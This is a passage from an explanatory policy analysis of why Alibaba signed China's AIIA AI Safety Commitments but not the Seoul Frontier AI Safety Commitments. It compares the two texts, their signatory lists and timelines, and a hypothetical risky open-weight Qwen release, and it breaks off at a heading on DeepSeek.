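# Why Alibaba signed China's AI safety commitments but not the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

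## The two pledges and where Alibaba stands

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), in which 16 companies promised to publish how they would measure and limit severe risks from their most capable AI models. On 24 December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body guided by a government ministry, released its own voluntary AI Safety Commitments (the AIIA commitments), with 17 Chinese companies as the first signatories. Alibaba Group, one of China's largest technology companies, signed the AIIA commitments but has not signed the Seoul commitments, though three smaller Chinese companies have.

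Alibaba's decision to sign only the Chinese commitments seems a little odd at first, because the two texts are alike. Singer (2025) compared them in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and found enough similar and sometimes identical wording to think that the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese ones. The texts do differ on risk thresholds, the levels of danger above which a developer promises in advance to act or stop. The Seoul commitments put far more weight on these. Even so, a company that had accepted the Chinese commitments would not seem to have had to promise much more to sign the Seoul ones.

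### Alibaba and Qwen

Alibaba is a Hangzhou company that became known for online shopping and now also sells cloud computing and AI. Its revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026 was 271.5 billion yuan (about $40.5 billion), according to Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth*, and its AI cloud and computing revenue grew 53 percent from a year earlier. Most of that cloud business is Alibaba Cloud, which rents out computing power and access to AI models.

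Qwen is Alibaba's family of AI models. The laboratory that builds them is in the same business segment as the Qwen apps for consumers and offices. That segment lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion in the same quarter, according to company results reported in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). The cloud segment made a profit of 8.8 billion yuan on the same measure.

Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models with open weights, which means that anyone can download, run and change their trained parameters. Developers downloaded them about 2.05 billion times in 2026 from Hugging Face, the main public library of such models, against 418 million downloads for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to 陈 (2026), in *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model*. (A larger figure of 3 billion also circulates. Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit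 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) assigns it to the preceding six months, while 陈 describes it as the cumulative total across all platforms, so the Hugging Face count is the safer one for comparisons.)

Alibaba's standing on capability is more mixed. Its flagship model, Qwen4-Max, launched on 16 November 2026 with closed weights. It scored 75.7 on DeepSWE, a coding test, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, it scored 48.5, well behind Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 at 67.2 (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

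Qwen's standing when the pledges were new matters more to the question of signing. In January 2025, Singer described the then-current Qwen 2.5 model as arguably world-class, and said it was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a range of tests. Alibaba was therefore making frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability. The Seoul commitments address these models, so irrelevance is not a good excuse for Alibaba's absence.

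### What a voluntary commitment is

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to follow practices that the law does not require. The company decides whether to sign and, within broad limits, how to keep the promise. If it breaks the promise, no regulator can fine it or close its service for that alone. Any pressure to comply comes from publicity, customers and the pledge's organisers.

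That pressure can still have some effect. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, notes that the AIIA commitments have no binding enforcement. But it also reports that the organisers asked signatories for details of their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025, less than three months after the signing, and takes this as a sign that they were serious. The Seoul commitments also set a deadline, asking companies to publish a safety framework before the next summit in early 2025. This document would set out how they would find, measure and limit severe risks. In the UK government's press release announcing the Seoul commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but added that they "will obviously have to be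 accompanied by other regulatory measures".

Alibaba must also follow Chinese law, whether or not it signs either pledge. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to carry out safety evaluations, which focus on keeping politically sensitive material out of the models' output (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*).

In China, however, voluntary pledges are less distinct from binding rules than the definition suggests. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups drew up recommendations and an industry self-discipline pledge, and Singer traces China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to that work. A Chinese company could reasonably treat an AIIA pledge as an early sign of future regulation.

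### The summits and the Chinese institutions

The Seoul commitments came out of a series of international summits on AI. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China, which was controversial. All 28 governments present signed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding text on cooperation over AI risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. At the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, the British and South Korean hosts also sought promises from companies. France and India hosted the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The organisers called it an "action" summit, and Concordia AI judged that it produced no concrete safety protocols like those from Bletchley and Seoul. China signed the closing statement in Paris, but Britain and the United States did not.

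The Chinese government took part in the summits and signed the statements issued at Bletchley and Paris. That makes it harder to argue that Chinese companies had to avoid the summits altogether, though a government's signature on a diplomatic text doesn't by itself give companies permission to make promises to foreign governments.

Four Chinese institutions stand behind the domestic pledge and its successor:

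- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is the part of the central government responsible for industrial policy, including much of the technology sector.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under MIIT.
- The AIIA is an industry alliance that MIIT guides and whose secretariat CAICT runs; CAICT's president is also the alliance's secretary-general.
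- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks, CAICT among them, that presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries. Singer and colleagues find its leaders' claim to government support credible but its exact relationship to the state unclear.

CAICT says in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), its report on AI safety governance, that it drafted the AIIA commitments itself and issued them through the alliance. The domestic pledge is an industry pledge in the sense that companies sign it, but its text came from a ministry's think tank.

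### The order of events

| Date | Event | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | Britain and South Korea announce the Seoul commitments with 16 signatories; Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up, is the only Chinese one | Absent |
| 24 December 2024 | The AIIA commitments appear with 17 Chinese signatories | Signs |
| 7 February 2025 | The UK government adds four companies to the Seoul list, two of them Chinese | Absent |
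| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit; CnAISDA launches at a side event | Not a founding member |
| 26 July 2025 | CAICT and other CnAISDA members release the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework (the 2025 Framework) in Shanghai, extending the AIIA commitments from six to seven | Already a signatory of the pledge that the Framework extends |

The exact day in December comes from Concordia AI; CAICT gives only the month. An English copy of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) is dated 1 December, which looks like a placeholder for the month. The difference does not affect the argument.

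When the Seoul list came out in May 2024, Alibaba had no domestic pledge to prefer, since the AIIA commitments came seven months later. Those commitments therefore can't explain Alibaba's absence from the Seoul list, unless the company already knew that such a pledge was coming, and there is no sign that it did.

Singer reports that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, but does not name the companies. Singer adds that the low Chinese turnout was not necessarily due to a lack of interest. Alibaba may have declined an invitation, failed to get clearance to accept one, or never received one, and the list of signatories does not show which.

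The second opportunity is more telling. On 28 January 2025 Singer suggested that the domestic pledge might foreshadow more Chinese signatures on the Seoul commitments, perhaps at the Paris summit. China had likewise launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative shortly before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. Ten days later the prediction came partly true when the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul list, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic AI (MLex, 2025). MiniMax and 01.AI had both signed the AIIA commitments in December, so they evidently did not see the domestic pledge as a substitute for the international one. Alibaba was in the same position that winter but did not sign the Seoul commitments. It almost certainly knew about them, since MLex noted that it was an investor in MiniMax, and Alibaba companies had backed Zhipu AI.

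Alibaba's absence since then is weaker evidence than it looks, because no other company had joined by September 2025 either. CAICT counted 20 signatories that month, the original 16 plus those four. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the pledge, has no update after 7 February 2025 in its log as of June 2026. The domestic list grew over the same period, from 17 companies to 22 by January 2026. Alibaba's failure to sign the Seoul commitments in, say, autumn 2025 therefore does not distinguish it from other non-signatories. The useful evidence about Alibaba in particular comes from May 2024 and the weeks before the Paris summit.

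Three explanations are worth testing against this record. The first is state guidance, meaning that Alibaba signs what Chinese authorities sponsor and is wary of making promises to foreign governments without a signal from its own government. The second is business interest. The Seoul commitments include publishing risk thresholds and promising to withhold a model that cannot be made safe enough, which could be costly for a company that releases its models freely and sells cloud services to the people who use them. The third is that international incentives are weak, so signing would have brought Alibaba little benefit abroad and staying out has done it little harm.

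More than one explanation may be true. Alibaba does not appear to have said publicly why it is not on the Seoul list, so its reasons have to be inferred from what it and comparable companies did and from who asked them to do it.

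## What the two texts commit a company to

The Seoul commitments are based on risk thresholds, while the AIIA commitments are good practices, such as employing a safety team, testing models before release and protecting users' data. The exact wording determines how much more Alibaba would have committed to by signing the Seoul text, and both texts leave much to the company's judgement.

### The Seoul commitments

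The Seoul text, published by the UK government, applies only to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read strictly, this definition covers few models at any one time and would exclude many of the smaller models that Alibaba releases.

The main duties are in eight numbered paragraphs. Signatories promise to:

- (I) assess risks across a model's life cycle, always before deployment and "as appropriate" before and during training, taking account of foreseeable misuse and of how well safeguards work;
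- (II) set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, give specific examples, and monitor how close each model comes;
- (III) explain how they will find and apply mitigations, such as changing a model's behaviour or guarding unreleased weights against theft;
- (IV) set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and not develop or deploy it at all if no mitigation can keep the risk below that level;
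- (V) keep investing in their ability to do these things, and take account of new standards and research;
- (VI) assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources, and keep their internal governance under review;
- (VII) report publicly on how they are carrying out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit;
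- (VIII) explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess the risks, the company's safety framework and its adherence to that framework.

The safety framework due by the Paris summit was to show how each signatory had met these commitments.

Under paragraphs II and IV, the most important ones, a company sets a written danger threshold, tests each model against it, adds safeguards if the model comes too close, and abandons the model if the safeguards are not enough. The company may define the threshold by a model's capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or deployment setting, as long as there is a way to check whether a model has crossed it.

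The text leaves signatories considerable discretion. It does not list the severe risks, so a signatory could set a threshold for cyberattacks and none for biological weapons. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the numbered paragraphs. Signatories may also change their approach as the science develops if they announce the change and give reasons, so a company could publicly raise a threshold shortly before its next model crossed it.

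The Seoul commitments give the foreign governments that hosted the summit no special access. The text refers repeatedly to a signatory's "home government", which for Alibaba means China's. Companies should take input on thresholds from trusted actors, including their home government where appropriate, and should share with such actors the details that they cannot publish. The text would not oblige Alibaba to give test results to Britain or South Korea, though a Chinese company might still dislike making a promise at an event hosted by foreign governments.

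Outside the numbered paragraphs, signatories affirm eight existing good practices. These include internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats, incentives for outsiders to report flaws, ways for users to recognise AI-generated images and sound, and public reports on what models can and cannot do.

### The AIIA commitments

The Chinese pledge is shorter than the Seoul commitments and has a wider scope. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), the English copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, lists six commitments and does not define frontier AI. The commitments apply to a signatory's AI models in general, with some extra attention to large ones.

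Commitment I comes closest to the core of the Seoul text. A signatory agrees to name a leader responsible for safety, set up specialist teams, manage risk throughout development and deployment, and outline how it will identify and reduce risks. It also agrees to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines" and to take appropriate safety measures when it open-sources models.

"Realistic" is a loose translation. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) repeats this commitment in Chinese and English, and the Chinese phrase means roughly "in line with actual needs". Neither version specifies whose needs count, how a company should measure its baseline, or what happens when a model falls short of it. A company would keep the commitment whether it treated its baseline as a strict threshold, refusing to release any model that failed, or as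 an internal target.

Under commitment II, dedicated experts red-team models before each release or update. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, where Chinese businesses and public services are likely to use them. Testing whether a medical chatbot gives reliable advice fits the clause. The clause doesn't call for testing whether the same model could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, although that would also count as red-teaming.

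Commitments III and IV concern data and infrastructure. Signatories promise to detect data poisoning (the planting of corrupt material in training data), encrypt operational data, control access to it, and stop models from leaking business secrets or private information. They also promise to monitor the hardware and software their systems run on, run regular penetration tests (simulated attacks), and prepare a response to security incidents. These security measures fit in a safety pledge because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and the English title of the 2025 Framework uses both words.

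In Commitment V, on transparency, signatories promise to disclose their safety measures, describe their models' capabilities, suitable uses and limitations, and inform the public of potential risks through model documentation, service agreements or other means. In Commitment VI, they promise to conduct research, including into bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and in embodied AI such as robots. They also promise to share their findings publicly.

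| Duty | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risk throughout a model's life cycle | Yes, for frontier models | Yes, for AI models generally |
| Assign responsibility within the company | Roles and sufficient resources | A named leader and specialist teams |
| Red-team models | For severe and novel threats, with internal and external testers | Before release or update, with dedicated experts |
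| Describe capabilities and limitations publicly | Yes | Yes |
| Study wider risks | Societal risks of frontier models | Bias, discrimination and uncontrollability in new applications |
| Set and explain risk thresholds | Yes | No, only self-defined baselines |
| Withhold a model if its risk stays too high | Yes | No |
| Publish a safety framework by a set date | Yes | No |
| Explain what part outsiders play | Yes | No, only a general acceptance of oversight |
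| Protect unreleased model weights | Yes | No specific duty |
| Protect training data and users' data | No specific duty | Yes |
| Run penetration tests and plan for incidents | No specific duty | Yes |
| Take safety measures for open-source releases | No separate duty | Yes, "appropriate" ones |

An engineer carrying out both texts might well spend more hours on the AIIA text's requirements for encryption, access control and incident response than on the Seoul text. But a company can meet all those requirements and still release whatever model it likes, while the extra duties in the Seoul text could require it to give up a product.

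### A dangerous open-weight model under each text

Suppose Alibaba is preparing to release a new Qwen model with open weights, and finds evidence in internal tests that the model would give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. This hypothetical case shows the difference between the pledges better than the clauses do on their own.

If Alibaba had signed the Seoul commitments, the first issue would be whether the model counted as frontier AI. A small model well behind the leaders might not, even if its biological knowledge were dangerous. If this model did count, Alibaba should already have published a framework with thresholds. One of them would probably concern biological weapons, though the text doesn't specifically require that. The company would then have to compare the test results with that threshold and consider which safeguards could reduce the risk.

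Open weights make this last step hard. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they can monitor its use when it runs on their own servers. Neither safeguard is dependable after an open release. The International AI Safety Report 2026, in a passage that China Daily quoted, warns that open-weight models "cannot be recalled once released" and that their safeguards are easier to remove. Paragraph I requires a signatory to consider foreseeable misuse, which includes someone removing the model's refusals.

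The commitments would probably block the open release, but Alibaba might still be able to offer the model in another form. It could remove dangerous biological material from the training data and retrain the model. It could also keep the weights private and offer the model through Alibaba Cloud with monitoring, since the Seoul text allows thresholds to depend on safeguards and on the setting of use. If neither step kept the risk below the threshold, Alibaba would have promised not to deploy the model at all.

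Even then, much would have depended on Alibaba's own judgement, because it would have set the threshold, chosen the tests and decided how much help to a novice was too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of the frameworks that twelve developers published after the Seoul summit, found many of their commitments too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. An Alibaba framework could easily have been just as vague, but outsiders would at least have had a public document to compare with the release.

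Under the AIIA commitments, Alibaba would have to red-team the model before release, which it has done in this example, including in fields that commitment II does not list. It would also have to apply its risk baseline, follow its own procedures for reducing risk and take appropriate measures for the open-source release. The pledge sets no standard for which measures are enough. They might include retraining the model without the dangerous data, or they might be only a licence that forbids harmful use, which would do little to stop a would-be attacker.

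The strongest remaining duty is to warn the public. Commitment V covers potential risks, which clearly include a known ability to help with biological weapons. But a detailed warning would also tell attackers which model to download, and the Chinese text, unlike the Seoul text, has no exception for disclosures that increase risk. Alibaba could presumably meet the commitment with a general statement about misuse.

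So Alibaba could release the weights with a warning, a restrictive licence and some refusal training without clearly breaking any clause. A critic could appeal to the opening promise that AI will remain "people-centered" and serve good ends, which is a fair moral objection but too general to settle a dispute about a particular model.

The Chinese government could still intervene, whichever pledge Alibaba had signed. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, the authorities may introduce a system that treats open-weight models differently according to their risk, which might eventually define "appropriate" measures. So far officials have been permissive. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in the open distribution of three recent Chinese models, DeepSeek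 V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3.

### How far the Chinese text follows Seoul

Singer argues that the Chinese commitments draw directly on the Seoul ones, citing their similar wording and shared promises about red-teaming, transparency and internal organisation. Singer also argues that an idea needs traceable Chinese roots to stay legitimate in Chinese policy, which would explain why China tends to launch a domestic version before joining an international effort.

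The wording supports the first part of this claim fairly well. Seoul signatories report their models' capabilities, limitations and "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", while AIIA signatories describe capabilities, applicable fields and limitations. Seoul signatories commit to building AI that helps with "the world's greatest challenges", and the last sentence of the original AIIA pledge is about "the most pressing challenges faced by society". Both texts also commit companies to managing risk throughout a model's life cycle.

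However, the closest matches come from the Seoul list of existing good practices, which stands outside the eight numbered paragraphs. Leading American developers had made almost the same promises to the White House in July 2023, before the Seoul text appeared in May 2024, so the Chinese drafters could have found the language there. The distinctive part of the Seoul text was its sequence of threshold, mitigation and stopping, and the only possible trace of that sequence in the Chinese text is the phrase about risk baselines. The drafters probably knew the Seoul text and borrowed from it, but they took mostly the easier commitments.

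They probably knew about the rest when they left it out. Concordia AI reports that in early 2025, when asking signatories for details of their safety work, CAICT referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both are safety frameworks of the kind Seoul signatories promised to publish. CAICT encouraged companies to share their own methods for evaluating risk, but the pledge didn't require them to set thresholds.

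Singer suggests a possible economic reason for the missing red lines. China wants AI to strengthen its economy, and the government wants to show that it welcomes the technology after its crackdown on tech companies during the COVID years, so fixed limits could look too restrictive. Parts of the pledge's wording fit this explanation. It opens with the need to seize "this new round of development opportunities" and presents safety as a support for high-quality development. The drafters were willing to impose burdensome duties on data and infrastructure, but they avoided limits that might prevent a launch.

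The wording may also have a simpler explanation, that the drafters wrote down the risks Chinese institutions already test for. CAICT's safety report of November 2025, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, found that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones look more at compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. An organisation used to the Chinese approach might write a pledge about testing, data and disclosure without ever deciding to exclude red lines.

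Some Chinese institutions have been open to thresholds elsewhere. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that the founding document of CnAISDA, to which CAICT belongs, calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, and Concordia AI published a risk management framework with explicit red lines for dangers such as biological misuse and cyberattacks. These examples suggest that CAICT was reluctant to make companies promise to obey red lines, rather than that red lines were politically unacceptable in themselves. This narrower version of Singer's point fits the evidence better.

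### What the 2025 Framework added

CAICT had an obvious chance to add thresholds when it led the release of the 2025 Framework that July, but it did not. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), which covers that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that the first five commitments were unchanged, the sixth was revised and a seventh was added.

The new sixth commitment is the first in either Chinese text to deal directly with misuse. Companies would strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI systems in "frontier fields" and prevent potential abuse in "high-risk scenarios". The text defines neither phrase. On the day of the release, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the drafters probably had these dangers in mind. But CAICT's long safety report four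 months later did not discuss them, which Concordia AI found surprising.

The Framework is stronger than the original pledge on misuse but weaker on loss of control. The old sixth commitment covered uncontrollable elements in agents and embodied AI, while the new one mentions neither these technologies nor the possibility that a system might escape control.

In the Qwen example, the new wording would make an open release harder to defend, because a company that had promised to prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios could hardly justify publishing a model it knew would help a novice make a biological weapon. But the Framework still has no threshold, stopping rule or duty to publish the company's reasoning, and Alibaba would decide for itself which scenarios were high-risk and what counted as prevention.

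Under the seventh commitment, on international cooperation, companies would take part in global dialogues on AI safety, exchange experience and best practice on managing risk, and support public education and training to narrow the gap in AI skills. Signing the Seoul commitments would be one natural way to act on this, but the text doesn't mention them, and a company could plausibly comply by sending speakers to conferences.

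Sources disagree over whether any company signed the Framework. Elmgren and colleagues describe a "second round of commitments" from which DeepSeek and other important parties were conspicuously absent. A reader commenting on their article called this highly misleading. The reader said that the Framework was a follow-up work plan from the AIIA, which companies had not signed because it set out future tasks, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original pledge.

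The official documents mostly support the view that companies did not sign the Framework. CnAISDA's text attributes the launch to the network's members, and no company was among the network's founding members. CAICT's accompanying announcement names Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and another government-affiliated think tank among the institutions that joined the release, but doesn't list any company signatures.

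A website that CAICT and the AIIA launched around the same time supports the same conclusion. Concordia AI found five new companies on it alongside the original 17, which include DeepSeek. The site also had short summaries of 43 common practices for carrying out the six commitments of the original pledge. The five newcomers therefore look like late signatories of the 2024 text. A separate round of signatures for all seven commitments would probably have produced a separate list, and Elmgren and colleagues do not give one.

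The reader's description of the Framework as an AIIA work plan isn't quite right either. A work plan would normally have tasks and dates, whereas the Framework is a pledge in the first person plural, with the same duties for developers as the original. The Framework also describes itself as an initiative of CnAISDA's members, led by CAICT, and not as an AIIA plan. In its announcement, CAICT undertakes to put the Framework into practice with "signing companies" through disclosure, testing and verification, but doesn't make clear which text those companies have signed. Most likely, they signed the 2024 pledge and CAICT expects them to follow the updated version.

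Alibaba's promise from December 2024 therefore still stands, including the first five commitments, which the Framework repeats. There is no good evidence that Alibaba has accepted the new language on misuse or international cooperation. There is also no evidence that it refused, since Elmgren and colleagues name only DeepSeek among the absentees. CAICT may well expect Alibaba to comply with all seven commitments, and Alibaba may intend to. But anyone who accuses the company of breaking its word should rely on the original six commitments.

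### What the wording can show about motive

Unlike the domestic pledge, the Seoul text would have required Alibaba to publish a framework, set thresholds that outsiders could check, and promise to withhold a model if necessary. A reluctance to accept thresholds would explain why Alibaba signed only the domestic pledge.

The thresholds need not have constrained Alibaba much, however, because it would have written them itself and could have set them so high that no Qwen model was likely to reach them soon. A company that only wanted good publicity could have signed in Seoul and published a vague framework. If Alibaba stayed out because of the thresholds, it either took the promise more seriously than the wording required or worried that a published limit would become harder to change as its models improved.

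The wording of the two texts is equally consistent with Alibaba following state guidance or having little incentive to sign an international pledge. In either case, it would have signed only the AIIA commitments, whatever the two texts said. The lack of red lines in the AIIA text is evidence more about CAICT, which drafted it, than about Alibaba. CAICT may have left them out because large companies objected, but no public record of the drafting shows this.

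Three Chinese start-ups, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, accepted the Seoul wording, so the text alone can't have made it impossible for a Chinese company to sign. If the thresholds did put Alibaba off, they must have looked more burdensome to a company in its position than to the start-ups.

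## Which companies signed which pledge

Only Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI signed both pledges. None of China's large technology companies signed the Seoul commitments, so Alibaba is in the same position as Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. A good explanation of why Alibaba didn't sign should probably apply to them too.

### The two lists

The China AI Industry Alliance listed its first 17 signatories under their legal names, and the English copy translates some of these so literally that they are hard to recognise. DeepSeek appears as DeepQuest, 01.AI as Zero One Everything, and MiniMax as Shanghai Xiyu. Under their familiar names, the 17 fall into three rough groups:

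| Type of company | Signed the AIIA commitments | Also signed the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups that build general-purpose models (4) | Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI, DeepSeek | Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI |
| Older AI companies (4) | SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, 4Paradigm | None |
| Platform, telecom and security companies (9) | Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance (through its cloud arm, Volcano Engine), Tencent, Huawei, China Mobile, China Telecom (through its AI subsidiary), 360 | None |

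The older AI companies became known before chatbots: SenseTime and Megvii for image recognition, iFlytek for speech recognition, and 4Paradigm for machine-learning software for businesses. Ant Group, a payments company that grew out of Alibaba, signed separately from it.

The Seoul list has 20 companies from six countries:

- United States (11): Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic AI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI
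- China (3): Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI
- South Korea (2): Naver and Samsung Electronics
- United Arab Emirates (2): G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute
- Canada (1): Cohere
- France (1): Mistral AI

The UK government's list has not changed since Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025. Counting only the first 17 signatories of the Chinese pledge, 34 companies have signed at least one of the two pledges.

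No large Chinese company signed the Seoul commitments. Evidently neither being Chinese nor being large was enough to prevent a company from signing, since China has more companies on the list than any country except the United States, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Samsung all signed.

The foreign signatories also include companies with businesses like Alibaba's. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out cloud computing. Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, were releasing open models when they signed. Both pointed this out in the UK government's press release, where Najwa Aaraj, the institute's chief executive, described the institute as "committed to open source its large language models". Having a cloud business or releasing open weights didn't stop these companies from signing, so neither is enough by itself to explain why Alibaba didn't.

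### How likely the pattern is by chance

Three of the four Chinese start-ups that signed the AIIA commitments also signed the Seoul commitments, while none of the other 13 AIIA signatories did. If three companies had been picked at random from these 17, the chance of getting only start-ups would be about 0.6 percent, since only four of the 680 possible groups of three consist entirely of start-ups.

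That number makes the evidence look stronger than it is, partly because the grouping came after the result. Anyone who looks for something that three names have in common will usually find it.Nreating the start-ups and the older AI companies as one group of eight AI specialists would have been just as natural, and three signers picked at random would all come from that group 8.2 percent of the time.

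The companies' decisions may also not have been independent. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the list on the same day, and the same approach from the British government, or a conversation between the two companies, may have persuaded both. If their decisions count as one, there were two independent decisions rather than three.

Some of the 17 had little reason to sign a pledge about frontier AI. A mobile phone operator or an image-recognition company could reasonably have thought it was meant for others. A fairer comparison might include only the nine with prominent general-purpose models of their own: the four start-ups plus Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent.

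These changes make a large difference to the result:

| Companies in the pool | Independent decisions to sign | Group that all the signers come from | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 3 | 4 start-ups | 0.6% |
| 17 | 3 | 8 AI specialists | 8.2% |
| 17 | 2 | 4 start-ups | 4.4% |
| 9 | 3 | 4 start-ups | 4.8% |
| 9 | 2 | 4 start-ups | 16.7% |

With the smaller pool and only two decisions, a result this lopsided would happen by chance about one time in six. The pattern is still probably real, but the calculation is only weak evidence for it.

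Nobody has published the list of companies the organisers invited, which is a more serious gap. If the organisers concentrated on start-ups, which may have been easier to reach and quicker to decide, the pattern of signatures reflects the organisers' choices more than the companies'. They seem unlikely to have overlooked Alibaba and Tencent while trying to get Chinese companies to sign, but there is no record either way.

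### What the pattern implies about Alibaba

Alibaba's absence from the Seoul commitments needs hardly any explanation by itself. If three of the 17 companies had been chosen at random to sign, Alibaba would have been left out 82 percent of the time. The absence of all nine platform, telecom and security companies is more informative, because a random draw would miss all nine only 8.2 percent of the time. That is also the probability that all three signers would be AI specialists, since the two descriptions refer to the same outcome.

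Baidu, Tencent and Huawei did not sign the Seoul commitments either, which counts against explanations specific to Alibaba. For example, Qwen's open weights may have deterred Alibaba from signing, but Baidu kept its main models closed in 2024. Baidu's absence would therefore need a separate explanation, and perhaps Tencent's and Huawei's would too.

The large companies may have stayed off the Seoul list for different reasons. Huawei's relations with Western governments were much worse than Alibaba's, and that alone might have kept it off a list announced by Britain. But without direct evidence about Alibaba, an explanation that covers most of the large companies should get more weight, because it is simpler than a separate one for each. For example, they may have had closer ties to the Chinese government, more to lose at home from a misstep, or less need for recognition abroad.

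### Why Zhipu signed first

Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company on the original list, and no public source fully explains why. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, wrote in a statement for the UK government's press release that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can) could transform many aspects of life and that it brought "the crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety". The statement doesn't mention the commitments or why Zhipu had accepted them when other Chinese companies had not.

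Zhipu may have signed because of its market position. Singer describes it as third in market share among companies that sell language models to Chinese businesses. A start-up in that position could benefit from being listed alongside OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, particularly if it hoped to win customers or investors abroad. MiniMax and 01.AI may have signed for the same reason nine months later. Alibaba was already known around the world and had less to gain from such an association. This is a guess based on the companies' circumstances, and none of them appears to have confirmed it.

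According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of Britain's approach to AI regulation, China did not sign the Seoul Declaration, the statement that governments issued at the Seoul summit. That did not prevent Zhipu, a Chinese company, from signing the commitments for companies. Zhipu may have had private clearance from the government, or may have judged that it didn't need any.

Several Chinese experts publicly praised the commitments on the same day. Ya-Qin Zhang, dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, welcomed the participation of Chinese companies. Yi Zeng, director of the Center for Long-term AI in China, described risk thresholds as central to making frontier AI safer. Their statements appeared in a British government press release, so prominent people in Beijing could openly associate themselves with the project. But a professor's endorsement is a much weaker commitment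 than a company's promise about its products, and it is weak evidence of what officials would have said to Alibaba.

### Alibaba's stakes in the signatories

Alibaba had invested in at least two of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. MLex lists Alibaba and Tencent as backers of both. It does not mention an Alibaba stake in the third, 01.AI, which the investor Kai-fu Lee founded, though that doesn't rule one out.

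These investments show that Alibaba either did not object to the Seoul commitments strongly enough to keep the start-ups it backed from signing, or lacked the influence to stop them. MLex doesn't give the size of the stakes, so it is hard to tell which. A minority investor would not normally decide whether a start-up signs a voluntary safety pledge, and may not be asked.

The investments do not seem to explain who signed. Tencent backed the same two start-ups and was also not on the Seoul list. Moonshot AI, another start-up that Singer describes as sponsored by Alibaba, had released a strong reasoning model by January 2025 but was on neither the Seoul list nor the first AIIA list. There is also no sign that Alibaba treated its start-ups' signatures as a substitute for its own. The commitments apply only to each signatory's own models, so Zhipu's promise does not cover anything the Qwen team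 releases.

### DeepSeek

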